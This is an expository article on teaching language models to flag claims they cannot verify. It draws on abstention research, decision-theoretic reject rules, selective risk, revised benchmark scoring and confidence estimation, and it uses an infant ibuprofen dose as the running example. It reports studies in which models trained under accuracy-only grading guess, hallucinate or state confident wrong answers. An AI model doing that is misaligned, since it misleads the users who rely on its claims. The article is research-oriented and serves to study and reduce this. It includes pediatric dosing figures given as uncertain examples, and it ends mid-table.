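# Training language models to recognize claims that need checking they cannot do

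## Claims a model cannot check for itself

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, trained on a very large body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People consult them on matters where mistakes have consequences. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* that parents increasingly use them for information about their children's health. In many of these conversations, the model makes claims it cannot confirm. A verification warning tells the reader that the model could not check a particular claim and that the reader should. Developers can add such warnings by rule, for instance to every answer about medicine or law. It is an open research problem whether a model can instead learn to recognize which claims need a warning, on any subject. Research on this problem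 draws on older work about abstention, which means declining to answer.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot without a search function how much ibuprofen to give a five-month-old who weighs 7 kg. In the reply, the parent reads that ibuprofen relieves pain and lowers fever, that the recommended dose is 2.5 ml up to three times in 24 hours, and that this is the current guideline. The tone is the same throughout, but some of these statements are much more reliable than others.

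The pharmacology is textbook matter. Countless texts repeat it, and a warning on it would only waste the parent's attention.

The dose is less certain. It matches *Ibuprofen for children*, from Britain's NHS, which allows 2.5 ml up to three times a day for babies of three to six months who weigh over 5 kg. *Weight-based Dosing of Ibuprofen in Children* (2024), from Ireland's HSE, gives almost the same volume, 2.6 ml at 7 kg. In the United States, the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Ibuprofen Dosing Table for Fever and Pain* (2024) rules out the drug below six months unless the child's doctor recommends it. The British and Irish figures also assume a liquid with 100 mg in 5 ml. *How to safely give ibuprofen*, from the US hospital Children's Minnesota, lists infant drops with 50 mg in 1.25 ml, which is twice as strong. At that strength, 2.5 ml would give this baby 100 mg, or about 14 mg per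 kilogram. *Accuracy of Caregiver Dosing of Acetaminophen and Ibuprofen for Febrile Children* (Alqahtani, Shati and colleagues, 2026) counts 5 to 10 mg per kilogram as correct. Whether the dose is right therefore depends on the country and the bottle, and the parent mentioned neither. The parent may not know the concentration, since 93% of the 330 caregivers in Alqahtani and colleagues' survey at a Saudi emergency department did not.

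"This is the current guideline" is the hardest part of the reply to support because it is a claim about what certain documents contain today. An older NHS page, *How and when to give ibuprofen for children*, last reviewed in June 2022, said a child on four doses a day could be given them four hours apart. The version reviewed in August 2026 spaces doses six to eight hours apart. A model that learned the older rule can keep repeating it and give good reasons for it. The Irish health service (HSE) marks guidance such as *Prescribing for Children* (2026) as "valid only on the day of printing". *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from cancer care, in which a European urology guideline recommended considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan in 2024 and dropped it in 2025. A confident rationale makes such outdated advice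 harder to spot, since the evidence it cites was once valid.

Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, wrote 630 patient scenarios around clinical recommendations that had changed between December 2025 and September 2026. Without outside sources, seven Gemini models followed the new recommendation 70.9% of the time on average, and often gave the old one instead. Web search added 4.6 percentage points, and giving the models the revised guideline added 15.0. The models also scored 11.1 points higher on American versions of a case than on international ones. They sometimes used British vocabulary, such as the emergency number 999, while applying criteria more typical of the United States, so a parent in Leeds could get a reply that sounds local but doesn't follow local guidance.

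### Three separate conditions

A claim needs a verification warning when it may be wrong, the model has no external check on it in the session, and the stakes are high. An external check means confirming the claim with something outside the model's memory, such as a search, a file, a calculation, a measurement or a person. The stakes are the harm that follows if the claim is wrong and someone acts on it.

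Each condition can hold without the others. A model with a search tool that guesses the release year of an obscure song may well be wrong, but it can search for the answer, and an error would harm nobody. A model without tools cannot check that Paris is the capital of France, but it doesn't need to. When a model with a calculator multiplies a child's weight of 7 kg by a dose of 7.5 mg per kilogram, an error could hurt the child, but the multiplication is easy and the calculator can confirm it. Even two conditions together are not enough to justify a warning. A model without tools cannot look up whether a paracetamol overdose can damage the liver, and a wrong answer could cause harm, but the claim is so well established that a warning would confuse people more than it would protect them.

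*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) includes a test in which the model must judge a claim with the evidence withheld. The paper does not treat a definite verdict in this test as a clear error, because earlier work found that models without sufficient evidence are still often right from memory. An unchecked claim is therefore not necessarily wrong, and a training set that gives unchecked and wrong claims the same label does not teach a model to recognize either.

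A model's error rate also doesn't show how much harm its errors could do. Bergamaschi and colleagues graded each management plan on a four-point scale by how severely it departed from the guideline. On this scale, leaving out routine monitoring is a minor deviation and an unsafe dose is a major one. On their main set of 3,200 scenarios, the unaided models followed the guideline fully between 71.6% and 83.1% of the time, but major deviations stayed below 1%, so most of the mistakes were of a kind that does limited harm. The potential for harm can also be higher when the error rate is the same. According to *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, an article on legal liability for medical AI, medication errors are about as common in children as in adults but carry a substantially greater potential for harm, and an infant cannot question or refuse a wrong dose.

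Of the three, the availability of a check is the one that a list of topics cannot capture, because it depends on the session rather than the subject. With a search engine, the chatbot can compare its 2.5 ml with the NHS page, but it still cannot tell which bottle the parent has. If the parent uploads a photograph of the label, the chatbot can check the strength but may still be unable to check the guideline. Without search or a photograph, it can check neither. The claim is worded identically in every case. A rule that adds a disclaimer to all medical answers would treat these sessions alike, flag the harmless pharmacology along with the dose, and miss a statement about how many arguments a function takes in a file that the user forgot to attach. Refusals based on topic have the same defect.

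A claim's topic is only a rough guide to how likely a model is to get it wrong. Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, gave four systems 60 cases of children's prescriptions, half of which contained a mistake. In English, GPT-5 judged 60.0% of the respiratory cases and 93.3% of the neurological cases correctly. Each group had only 15 cases, so the exact figures mean little, but accuracy varied widely within what would be a single subject on any topic list.

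One sentence can also contain claims that need different kinds of checking. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) asked six freely available chatbots for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. In one reply, Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg of meropenem a day for a 10 kg toddler and converted this to 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. Checking the conversion with a calculator would have shown that it is wrong by a factor of ten. The daily dose is also less than half of what the specialists considered right, but finding that error would have required the medical literature or a specialist.

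Checking a claim against a source makes errors less likely but does not rule them out. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models the old recommendation and the text of the updated guideline for each of 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of its answers but applied it fully in 77.9%. Many of the incomplete answers were still clinically acceptable. Even so, a reply that cites the right document may need a warning about how it applied the document, so training should not teach a model to drop every warning once it has a source.

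### Four replies that look alike

The chatbot could have answered the parent's question cautiously in several ways. It could abstain because it is uncertain, saying that it does not know the dose for so young a baby. It could refuse on policy grounds, saying that it does not give dosing advice, a policy that would apply even if it knew the dose. It could request missing information by asking what country the parent is in and what strength the label shows. Or it could give 2.5 ml as the British dose for the 100 mg in 5 ml liquid, and add that it has not been able to look this up and that the parent should compare it with the leaflet before giving any. Only this last reply contains a verification warning, and it gives the parent both a usable answer and a specific thing to do.

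The remedies also differ. Better knowledge removes the need to abstain but does not affect a policy refusal. Asking the user for information makes sense only if they can supply it, and warning them makes sense when they can check something the model cannot.

Studies of abstention do not always distinguish these replies, which affects their results. Researchers usually have another language model sort the thousands of replies, following written instructions. Under the instructions in *TRAPSBench* (2026), a test built on physics questions about videos, a hedged reply that still commits to an answer, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but probably 2.5 ml", counts as an answer. The instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025) include expressions of high uncertainty among the forms of abstention, and exclude direct answers that lack sufficient caveats. The same reply could therefore raise a model's abstention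 rate on *AbstentionBench* and lower it on *TRAPSBench*. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) separates abstention from doubt, safety refusals and partial answers, and proposes scoring only abstention alongside right and wrong answers. He leaves partial answers, the category closest to a verification warning, as an open question for longer and interactive exchanges. That gap matters here because much of the evidence on abstention comes from tests with one short answer per question.

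In practice, models rarely ask for more information. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), models could identify a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it. When given only the question, they typically answered more than 95% of the time, and 80 to 95% of the replies contained an answer without a refusal or a clarifying question. Models evidently need to be trained both to detect a problem and to act on it.

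### How a model comes to write such a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next given the text so far, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. It does not consult a source during this process unless a developer has connected a tool. The model produces "This is the current guideline" in the same way as "ibuprofen brings down a fever". The phrase about the guideline may be very likely simply because medical writing often contains it, so the probability of a phrase is not the probability that it is true.

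The arithmetic depends on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first set them by having the model predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next and trains the model on example questions paired with the replies the developers want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring procedure rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. Omissions in the scoring therefore strongly affect what the model learns. Ravikumar points out that on a question with four options, a random guess earns 0.25 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so a model trained on such scores learns to guess.

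A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Hambrick and colleagues, for example, found references to articles that do not exist. *Abstain-R1* (2026) argues that in medicine and law a fluent hallucination can do more damage than an open "I don't know", because people are more likely to trust and act on it.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a calibrated model states a hundred doses with 80% confidence each, about eighty are right. Calibration bears on whether a claim may be wrong, but not on whether a search tool is available or what would happen to a baby given a wrong dose.

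Some researchers look inside the model instead. A model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from these activations, such as whether a question has a proper answer. The usual measure of a probe's success is the AUROC, the probability that its scores correctly order two randomly chosen questions, one from each class (for example, one answerable and one unanswerable). Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.0.

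### The conditions or their surface cues

A model that has learned the three conditions and a model that has learned to react to "mg", "baby" and "dose" would both attach a warning to the ibuprofen reply. Hambrick and colleagues' results show how little one kind of question helps to distinguish them. Claude acknowledged uncertainty about its own ability in all 18 of its replies, ChatGPT in none, and the average across the six chatbots was 37%. Every question concerned a critically ill patient and a difficult dose, so a warning was appropriate each time, and a model that warns about every antibiotic dose would also have scored 18 out of 18. About 69% of Claude's doses agreed with the literature, but because all of them carried a warning, the warnings could not help a doctor identify the doses that didn't.

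In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) measured how large the effect of surface cues can be. He distinguished whether an answer is correct from whether the question should be answered at all, and trained probes for the second property, called answerability, on five models with 2 to 14 billion weights. On the SelfAware benchmark, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier given only the question's words reached 0.87, because the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and used different vocabulary. Wagner also tested questions posted on Reddit, some of which rest on a false assumption. There the words alone gave 0.59, and the corresponding probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. The probes still detected something beyond vocabulary, though much less than the SelfAware scores suggested.

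The remedy is to keep the wording nearly the same and change the condition. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) builds pairs of questions that differ only in a name, with one asking about a real person or place and the other about an invented one. The parent's question can be varied in a similar way. If the conversation includes the leaflet, the model should no longer warn that it could not check the dose. If the leaflet is included but the strength of the liquid is left out, the model should still warn about the strength. If the figure is needed to settle a quiz question rather than to fill a syringe, there is less reason for any warning, although the question still contains "mg" and "baby".

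## When to answer, warn, check or abstain

An ibuprofen dose that a model states can be equally likely to be wrong in a quiz and in a conversation with a parent, but only the parent needs a warning. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, provides a way to calculate this difference. The method is to assign a value to each outcome, then choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the simplest version, the model can either answer or abstain.

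### The reject rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern recognition system that can reject an input instead of assigning it to a category. The rule carries over to a language model that can abstain. Let a correct answer be worth +1, a wrong answer −L and an abstention −C. L grows with the stakes, and C is the cost of leaving the person without an answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected value is

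p − L(1 − p) = p(1 + L) − L.

Abstaining is worth −C whatever p is. Answering is at least as good when p(1 + L) − L ≥ −C, and solving for p gives

p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the answer threshold. In a quiz where an error loses one point and a blank loses nothing, L = 1 and C = 0, so the threshold is 0.5. For the baby's dose, suppose a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good. With L = 19 and C = 0, the threshold rises to 0.95. But silence can also do harm, since a parent who gets no dose may guess one. With C = 2, the threshold drops to 0.85. If C were as large as L, the threshold would be zero, because even a certain error would be no worse than silence. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for language models in *UtilityBench* and justify C by the extra work that a needless refusal creates for customer support or another system.

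The threshold depends only on the relative sizes of these values, so multiplying all three by ten or adding the same amount to each doesn't change it. A grader can therefore reward abstention instead of punishing errors without changing when it is best to answer.

The rule assumes p is known. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that Chow derived the trade-off for a known likelihood ratio, meaning the system already has the right probabilities. A language model has only an estimate, and a small error in it matters a lot when the stakes are high. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.96 but its true chance of being right is 0.90. At L = 19, the expected value of answering is 0.96 − 0.04 × 19 = 0.2 by the model's estimate, but the real value is 0.90 − 0.10 × 19 = −1.0. At L = 1, the same overconfidence would not change the decision, because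 0.96 and 0.90 are both far above the threshold of 0.5.

### Coverage and selective risk

Developers often cannot put numbers on L and C. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving system that hands control back to the driver, where it is hard to say how bad a handover is relative to a mistake. Developers can instead set an acceptable error rate and have the model answer as many questions as possible without exceeding it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) calls this the bounded-improvement model and contrasts it with Chow's cost-based model.

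It relies on coverage, which is the share of questions that the model answers, and selective risk, which is the error rate among those answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, called the tension between them the risk-coverage trade-off. In the invented example below, a model answers ten questions in decreasing order of confidence.

| Questions answered | Confidence in the latest answer | Latest answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
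|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.98 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.96 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.91 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.86 | wrong | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | 0.80 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.72 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.60 | wrong | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | 0.55 | right | 90% | 22.2% |
| 10 | 0.35 | wrong | 100% | 30.0% |

At L = 1 and C = 0, Chow's threshold is 0.5, and the model answers nine questions. It gets seven right and two wrong, for a score of 5. At L = 19 the threshold is 0.95, and the model answers three questions, all correctly, for a score of 3. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have scored 7 − 2 × 19 = −31. A developer who doesn't know L or C but will accept a selective risk of 15% can let the model answer seven questions.

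Plotting the last column against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under this curve summarizes how well the confidence scores rank the answers, and lower is better. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) describes it as selective risk aggregated over all possible thresholds. With ten questions, the area is roughly the average of the last column, here 0.128. A perfect ranking would put the three wrong answers last and score 0.065, while a random ranking would average 0.30.

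The area can also mislead by penalizing highly confident errors too heavily. If the wrong answer in fifth place had been the model's most confident one, and the four right answers above it had each moved down a place, the area would jump to 0.337. That is worse than random, even though the AUROC would be 0.62, still better than chance. The area rises so much because an error in the first answer makes the selective risk 100% there and also raises it in the rows that follow. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes this effect and proposes dividing errors by all questions, including those the model declined. On that measure, the same move raises the score only from 0.10 to 0.14, against 0.165 for a random ranking. Highly confident errors about a baby's dose do deserve a heavy penalty, because they reach the parent without a warning, but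 that penalty should be set explicitly through L rather than result from the choice of denominator.

### Guarantees from a calibration sample

The model in the table made no errors above 0.95, but it gave only three answers there, which is weak evidence that the threshold is safe. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure limits the true error rate. It ranks a sample of examples with known answers by confidence, then searches for a threshold at which an upper bound on the selective risk stays below the target. The bound comes from the binomial distribution. When a model makes no errors in m answers, the bound b satisfies (1 − b)^m = δ, where δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ = 5% and three answers, b is 63%. It takes 59 answers without an error to bring b below 5%, and more if the developer tries several thresholds on the same sample.

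Geifman and El-Yaniv applied this to an image classifier that mislabeled about 6.5% of small photographs. With δ set at 0.1% and a target error rate of 1%, the classifier still labeled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. The scores must rank the answers sensibly, but they don't have to be accurate probabilities. This is an advantage over Chow's rule because a model can be overconfident throughout and still rank its answers well.

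Conformal abstention offers a related guarantee with simpler arithmetic. Suppose a developer has 199 calibration questions and wants the model to have at most a 5% chance of answering a new question incorrectly. The developer sets the lowest confidence threshold at which the model answers no more than nine of the 199 incorrectly. The limit is nine rather than ten because the method counts the new question as a possible tenth error. In outline, at most ten of the 200 questions then get wrong answers, and if the new question is equally likely to be any of the 200, its chance of being one of those ten is at most 10/200, or 5%. This works with any model and any confidence score, though a poor score makes the model abstain more.

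The method's guarantee is easy to overstate because the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the model doesn't answer. A model that answers only half of them can be wrong in 10% of its answers. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* therefore lists standard conformal risk control as a non-selective method, separate from methods that limit the risk among selected cases. The 5% is also an average, so it doesn't limit the error rate for a particular group of questions. If one question in ten concerns infants, the model can get half of those wrong and still meet the target by making no mistakes elsewhere.

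An even more serious limitation is the assumption that the new question could equally well have been one of the calibration questions. This fails if the developer calibrated on adult medicine and the parent asks about a baby. It can also fail if a health service revises its guidance, even when the questions stay the same. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound makes much the same assumption, that both samples come from one distribution. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested a simpler threshold on models' estimates of their own correctness and found that a small change in the questions can make such a threshold perform poorly. After calibration on one set of trivia questions, a threshold of 0.75 did worse on another set than a prompt that simply offered "I abstain" as a possible reply. This kind of guarantee is useful for a stable product with a known stream of questions, but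 it cannot establish that a model will recognize doubtful claims in an unseen domain.

### Adding a warning and a tool

Besides Chow's two actions, a chatbot could give the parent the dose with a warning to verify it, or look the dose up before replying. To compare the four options, let p = 0.9 and L = 19, and let abstention be worth 0. Checking takes the reader time and trouble, which we score as −0.3, and we score the model's own check with a tool as −0.1. For now, we assume that either check finds every error and that an error found in time is worth 0.

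| Action | Value at L = 19 | Value at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without a warning | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| Answer with a warning, reader always checks | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Answer with a warning, reader checks half the time | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Check with a tool, then answer | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

At high stakes, a bare answer is worth 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1.0, so under Chow's rule the model should abstain, which is worth 0. An answer with a warning is worth 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 if the reader always checks. If the reader checks only a fraction r of the time, it is worth 0.6r − 1.0(1 − r) = 1.6r − 1, which is better than abstaining only when r exceeds 0.625. If the model has a suitable tool, checking with it is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, more than either warning or abstaining.

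In the quiz, where L = 1, the bare answer is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Adding a warning lowers this to 0.8 − 0.2r, so the warning wastes more time when the reader is more diligent. A tool check gains nothing either, because it prevents an average loss of 0.1 but itself subtracts 0.1.

A warning improves on a bare answer when the expected harm, (1 − p)L, is greater than the burden of the reader's check, here 0.3. The share of readers who check affects the size of the improvement but not whether there is one. At L = 19 the condition holds for any p below 0.984, and at L = 1 for any p below 0.7. The statement that ibuprofen lowers fever might have p = 0.999, so even at L = 19 its expected harm is 0.019, far below 0.3. It therefore needs no warning, although it appears in the same reply as the dose.

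Whether a warning also beats abstention depends on the reader. If the reader always checks, a warned answer is worth p − 0.3, and at L = 19 it is the best choice without a tool for every p between 0.3 and 0.984. Under Chow's rule, the model would abstain whenever p is below 0.95, so warnings mostly replace abstentions rather than bare answers. If readers check only half the time, the range where a warning is best shrinks to between about 0.92 and 0.984. A higher penalty for abstaining, C, widens it again. With C = 0.5 in the original example, a warned answer beats abstention once the checking rate r exceeds 0.31, and with C above 1 it does so even if nobody checks.

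Real checks miss some errors. If the reader always checks but catches only 80% of errors, the value at high stakes falls from 0.6 to 0.22. The tool has to catch about 90% of errors to match a warning to a perfect reader. That rate cannot be taken for granted, because the strongest model in Zeng and colleagues' study often failed to apply a revised guideline fully even when given the text. The model also cannot use a search to read the label on the parent's bottle, so the best reply may use the tool for one claim and a warning for another.

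The numbers are invented, and how often real readers check has to be measured. But the calculation represents each of the three conditions for a warning separately: the chance of error is 1 − p, the stakes are L, and the external check is a row of the table that exists only in some sessions.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Whether a model learns to abstain depends partly on how developers score it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual scoring teaches models to guess. They published a later version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

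Kalai and colleagues start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Any language model can also be used to classify statements as valid or erroneous, by accepting those it gives a high enough probability. They prove that a calibrated model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate as such a classifier. Where the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the classifier can rely only on memory. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, even if the data contain no false statements. Models rarely get country capitals wrong because capitals appear so often in the data. This helps explain why a chatbot can be reliable on what ibuprofen does but unreliable on what a particular leaflet says.

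Later training could teach the model to abstain on such facts. But most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or "I don't know". In the terms of Chow's rule, L and C are both 0, so the threshold is 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining never maximizes the expected score under right-or-wrong grading, whatever a test-taker believes about the correct answer, because some answer always has a chance above zero of being correct.

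"Why Language Models Hallucinate" found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". On the exception, WildBench, admitting ignorance could earn 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6.

The effect on rankings can be large. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues measured these results for two OpenAI models:

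| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

The o4-mini model has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made more than three times as many errors. Any penalty above about 0.08 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. At a penalty of 1 point, GPT-5-mini scores −0.05 per question and o4-mini scores −0.56, so both would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

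Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors and telling the model the penalty. The instructions for each question include a threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error loses t/(1 − t) points. With L = t/(1 − t) and C = 0, Chow's rule gives t as the answer threshold. The penalty is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75, 9 at t = 0.9 and 19 at t = 0.95. The 2026 version mostly uses an equivalent scale, on which an error earns 0 and an abstention earns t, because it is easier to understand that an abstention is worth, for example, 75% of a correct answer.

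Exams such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT have penalized errors. The proposal adds a stated confidence threshold and uses it in established benchmarks instead of special tests for hallucination. If the threshold is secret, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does can each score best under some penalty, so the choice between them is subjective. If the question includes the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below it. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. An evaluator can test for it by comparing accuracy and error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

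In the 2026 version they also tested whether the change would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces hallucination, in which a model writes two answers and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With the scoring stated and a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. With the scoring stated and no penalty, abstaining would be pointless, so the method picked the better of the two answers instead. The score rose slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, but this comparison is less direct because the method was different.

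### Objections to the proposal

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, argues that improving accuracy will not eliminate hallucinations, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy will therefore never reach 100%. Search does not remove the incentive to guess, since right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing useful.

Another suggestion is to keep the accuracy score unchanged and report calibration next to it, as the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam does. Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error does not measure hallucination, because a model that gives only wrong answers, each with a stated confidence of 0%, has no calibration error. This is a fair criticism of the score, but a reader would still be better off with the 0% labels than without them.

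Rescoring benchmarks may also do less than its supporters hope. Ravikumar, who favors it, considers it necessary but not sufficient. New scoring directly changes the leaderboards that rank finished models, but it affects training rewards only where developers train on the benchmark, and it does not settle companies' product choices, such as how cautious a medical chatbot should be. Models would also have to follow the threshold stated in the prompt, and Moon found that small open models hardly do.

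A harder objection is that real users do not state thresholds. The parent asks for a dose and says nothing about L. A model could follow every stated t perfectly and still be unable to choose a suitable one itself, such as 0.95 for an infant's dose and 0.5 for a quiz question. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated threshold are closer to real use and, with suitable scores for each question, could measure whether a model judges the severity of errors. They prefer to state the threshold because people disagree about harms, whereas even an arbitrary threshold allows objective grading once everyone can see it. That is a good reason to design a benchmark this way, but the benchmark then tests only part of the ability in question, because the examiner has already estimated the stakes.

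The scoring also has no category for answers with a verification warning, only for correct answers, errors and abstentions. Kalai and colleagues describe this scheme as deliberately simple. A grader has to count a warned answer as either an abstention or a plain answer, and if it counts as a plain answer, the warning adds nothing to the score. Kalai and colleagues also remark that it may be better to withhold doubtful answers from users who disregard low-confidence warnings, which is the case of a small r in the example above.

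The scoring can be extended to cover warnings, but if a wrong answer with a warning lost no points and a right one still received the full point, a model would do best to put a warning on everything. A grader can prevent this by deducting points from every warned answer for the effort of checking it. With a deduction of 0.3 and readers who always check, a warning improves the expected score only when (1 − p)L is above 0.3, as in the four-action example. If readers check a fraction r of the time, the deduction becomes 0.3r, and a wrong answer with a warning should also lose (1 − r)L points. At L = 19 and r = 0.625, a warned error loses about 7 points, compared with 19 for an error without a warning.

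## What a model's confidence and internal states reveal

The rules for answering, warning and abstaining all require an estimate of p, the probability that a claim is correct. Researchers estimate p from the probabilities of the words the model writes, from repeated answers to the same question, from the model's own assessment and from its activations. These methods differ widely in how much computation they need, and some miss whole classes of error.

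### Token probability

A model already computes token probabilities, so a confidence score based on them takes almost no extra computation. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) uses the mean probability of the answer's tokens, which requires no further run of the model.

The method works best when the whole answer is one token. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options, and found that the largest assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, because the models chose it too rarely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback also distorted the probabilities, though flattening them all by the same factor largely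 corrected this on three tests.

Longer answers are harder to score. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked the small model Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The average token probability was about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the rest, and the two groups overlapped heavily. The five most confident wrong answers averaged about 0.95. Refusals also scored highly because the model fluently produces a stock phrase about its knowledge cutoff. Scores also depend on wording. "2.5 ml three times a day" and "three daily doses of 2.5 ml" are the same advice, but the model splits probability between them, so each can score low even when the dose is not in doubt.

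### Agreement among repeated answers

A way around the wording problem is to have the model answer several times and compare the meanings. The two-answer method that Kalai and colleagues tested on GPT-5 is a minimal version. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a finer measure. They sample ten answers to a question, and a second language model judges whether each pair of answers implies one another. Answers that do so form a cluster with a single meaning. If P(c) is the probability of cluster c, the semantic entropy is

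H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

In the simplest variant, P(c) is the share of the ten answers that fall in cluster c. If all ten give the baby's dose as 2.5 ml, however they are worded, H is 0. If seven give 2.5 ml and three give 5 ml, H is 0.61. If all ten give different doses, H is at its maximum, 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, from trivia to life sciences. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. Semantic entropy needs no labeled examples, so it doesn't depend on a training domain.

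The method requires generating ten answers instead of one, then comparing them. Long replies take more computation because they contain many claims. From GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, Farquhar and colleagues extracted 150 factual claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to every question. The extra computation produces a score for each claim, which a verification warning needs.

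Semantic entropy detects errors that vary from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right mutation on one run and a similar one on another. Semantic entropy cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. A model that learned the old NHS rule of four hours between ibuprofen doses could repeat it in all ten answers and score 0, which would wrongly suggest that the answer was reliable. All ten could also assume the same strength of liquid ibuprofen, even though the parent never mentioned the strength. The method also flagged a correct answer when some responses dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998, because it counted the two dates as different meanings.

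### Asking the model about its own answer

Stated confidence is a number or phrase that the model writes when asked how sure it is. It works with any chatbot and uses a few more tokens, or a second call if the model judges a finished answer. Small models may fail even to answer in the requested format. In a five-item pilot for *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, the best prompt got a usable number from the SmolVLM model only once.

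A model's stated confidence can vary for reasons unrelated to what it knows. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between their knowledge and a misleading document. In six of them, lower stated confidence went with a greater tendency to follow the document, although the correlations were weak (−0.16 to −0.23). In Claude, the correlation was close to zero. Its confidence varied plausibly from case to case, but the variation followed how the instructions were framed rather than what Claude knew.

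Kadavath and colleagues show a model a question with its own proposed answer and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. Instead of having the model write a number for its confidence, they take one more short run and measure the probability it assigns to "(A)", which they call P(True). Without examples in the prompt, the values cluster around 0.5 and are poorly calibrated, but twenty examples largely fix the calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judges one of them also helps, mainly on tasks with short answers. Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models, perhaps because an answer that a model is likely to write also looks plausible to it. In Farquhar and colleagues' comparison, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.698.

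P(IK), for "I know", is an estimate made before the model writes an answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question in the TriviaQA trivia collection and measured the share that were correct. They then added an extra output to the model and fine-tuned the whole network to predict that share from the question alone. Training takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each question needs only one pass through the model. The table gives the AUROC for the largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

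| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
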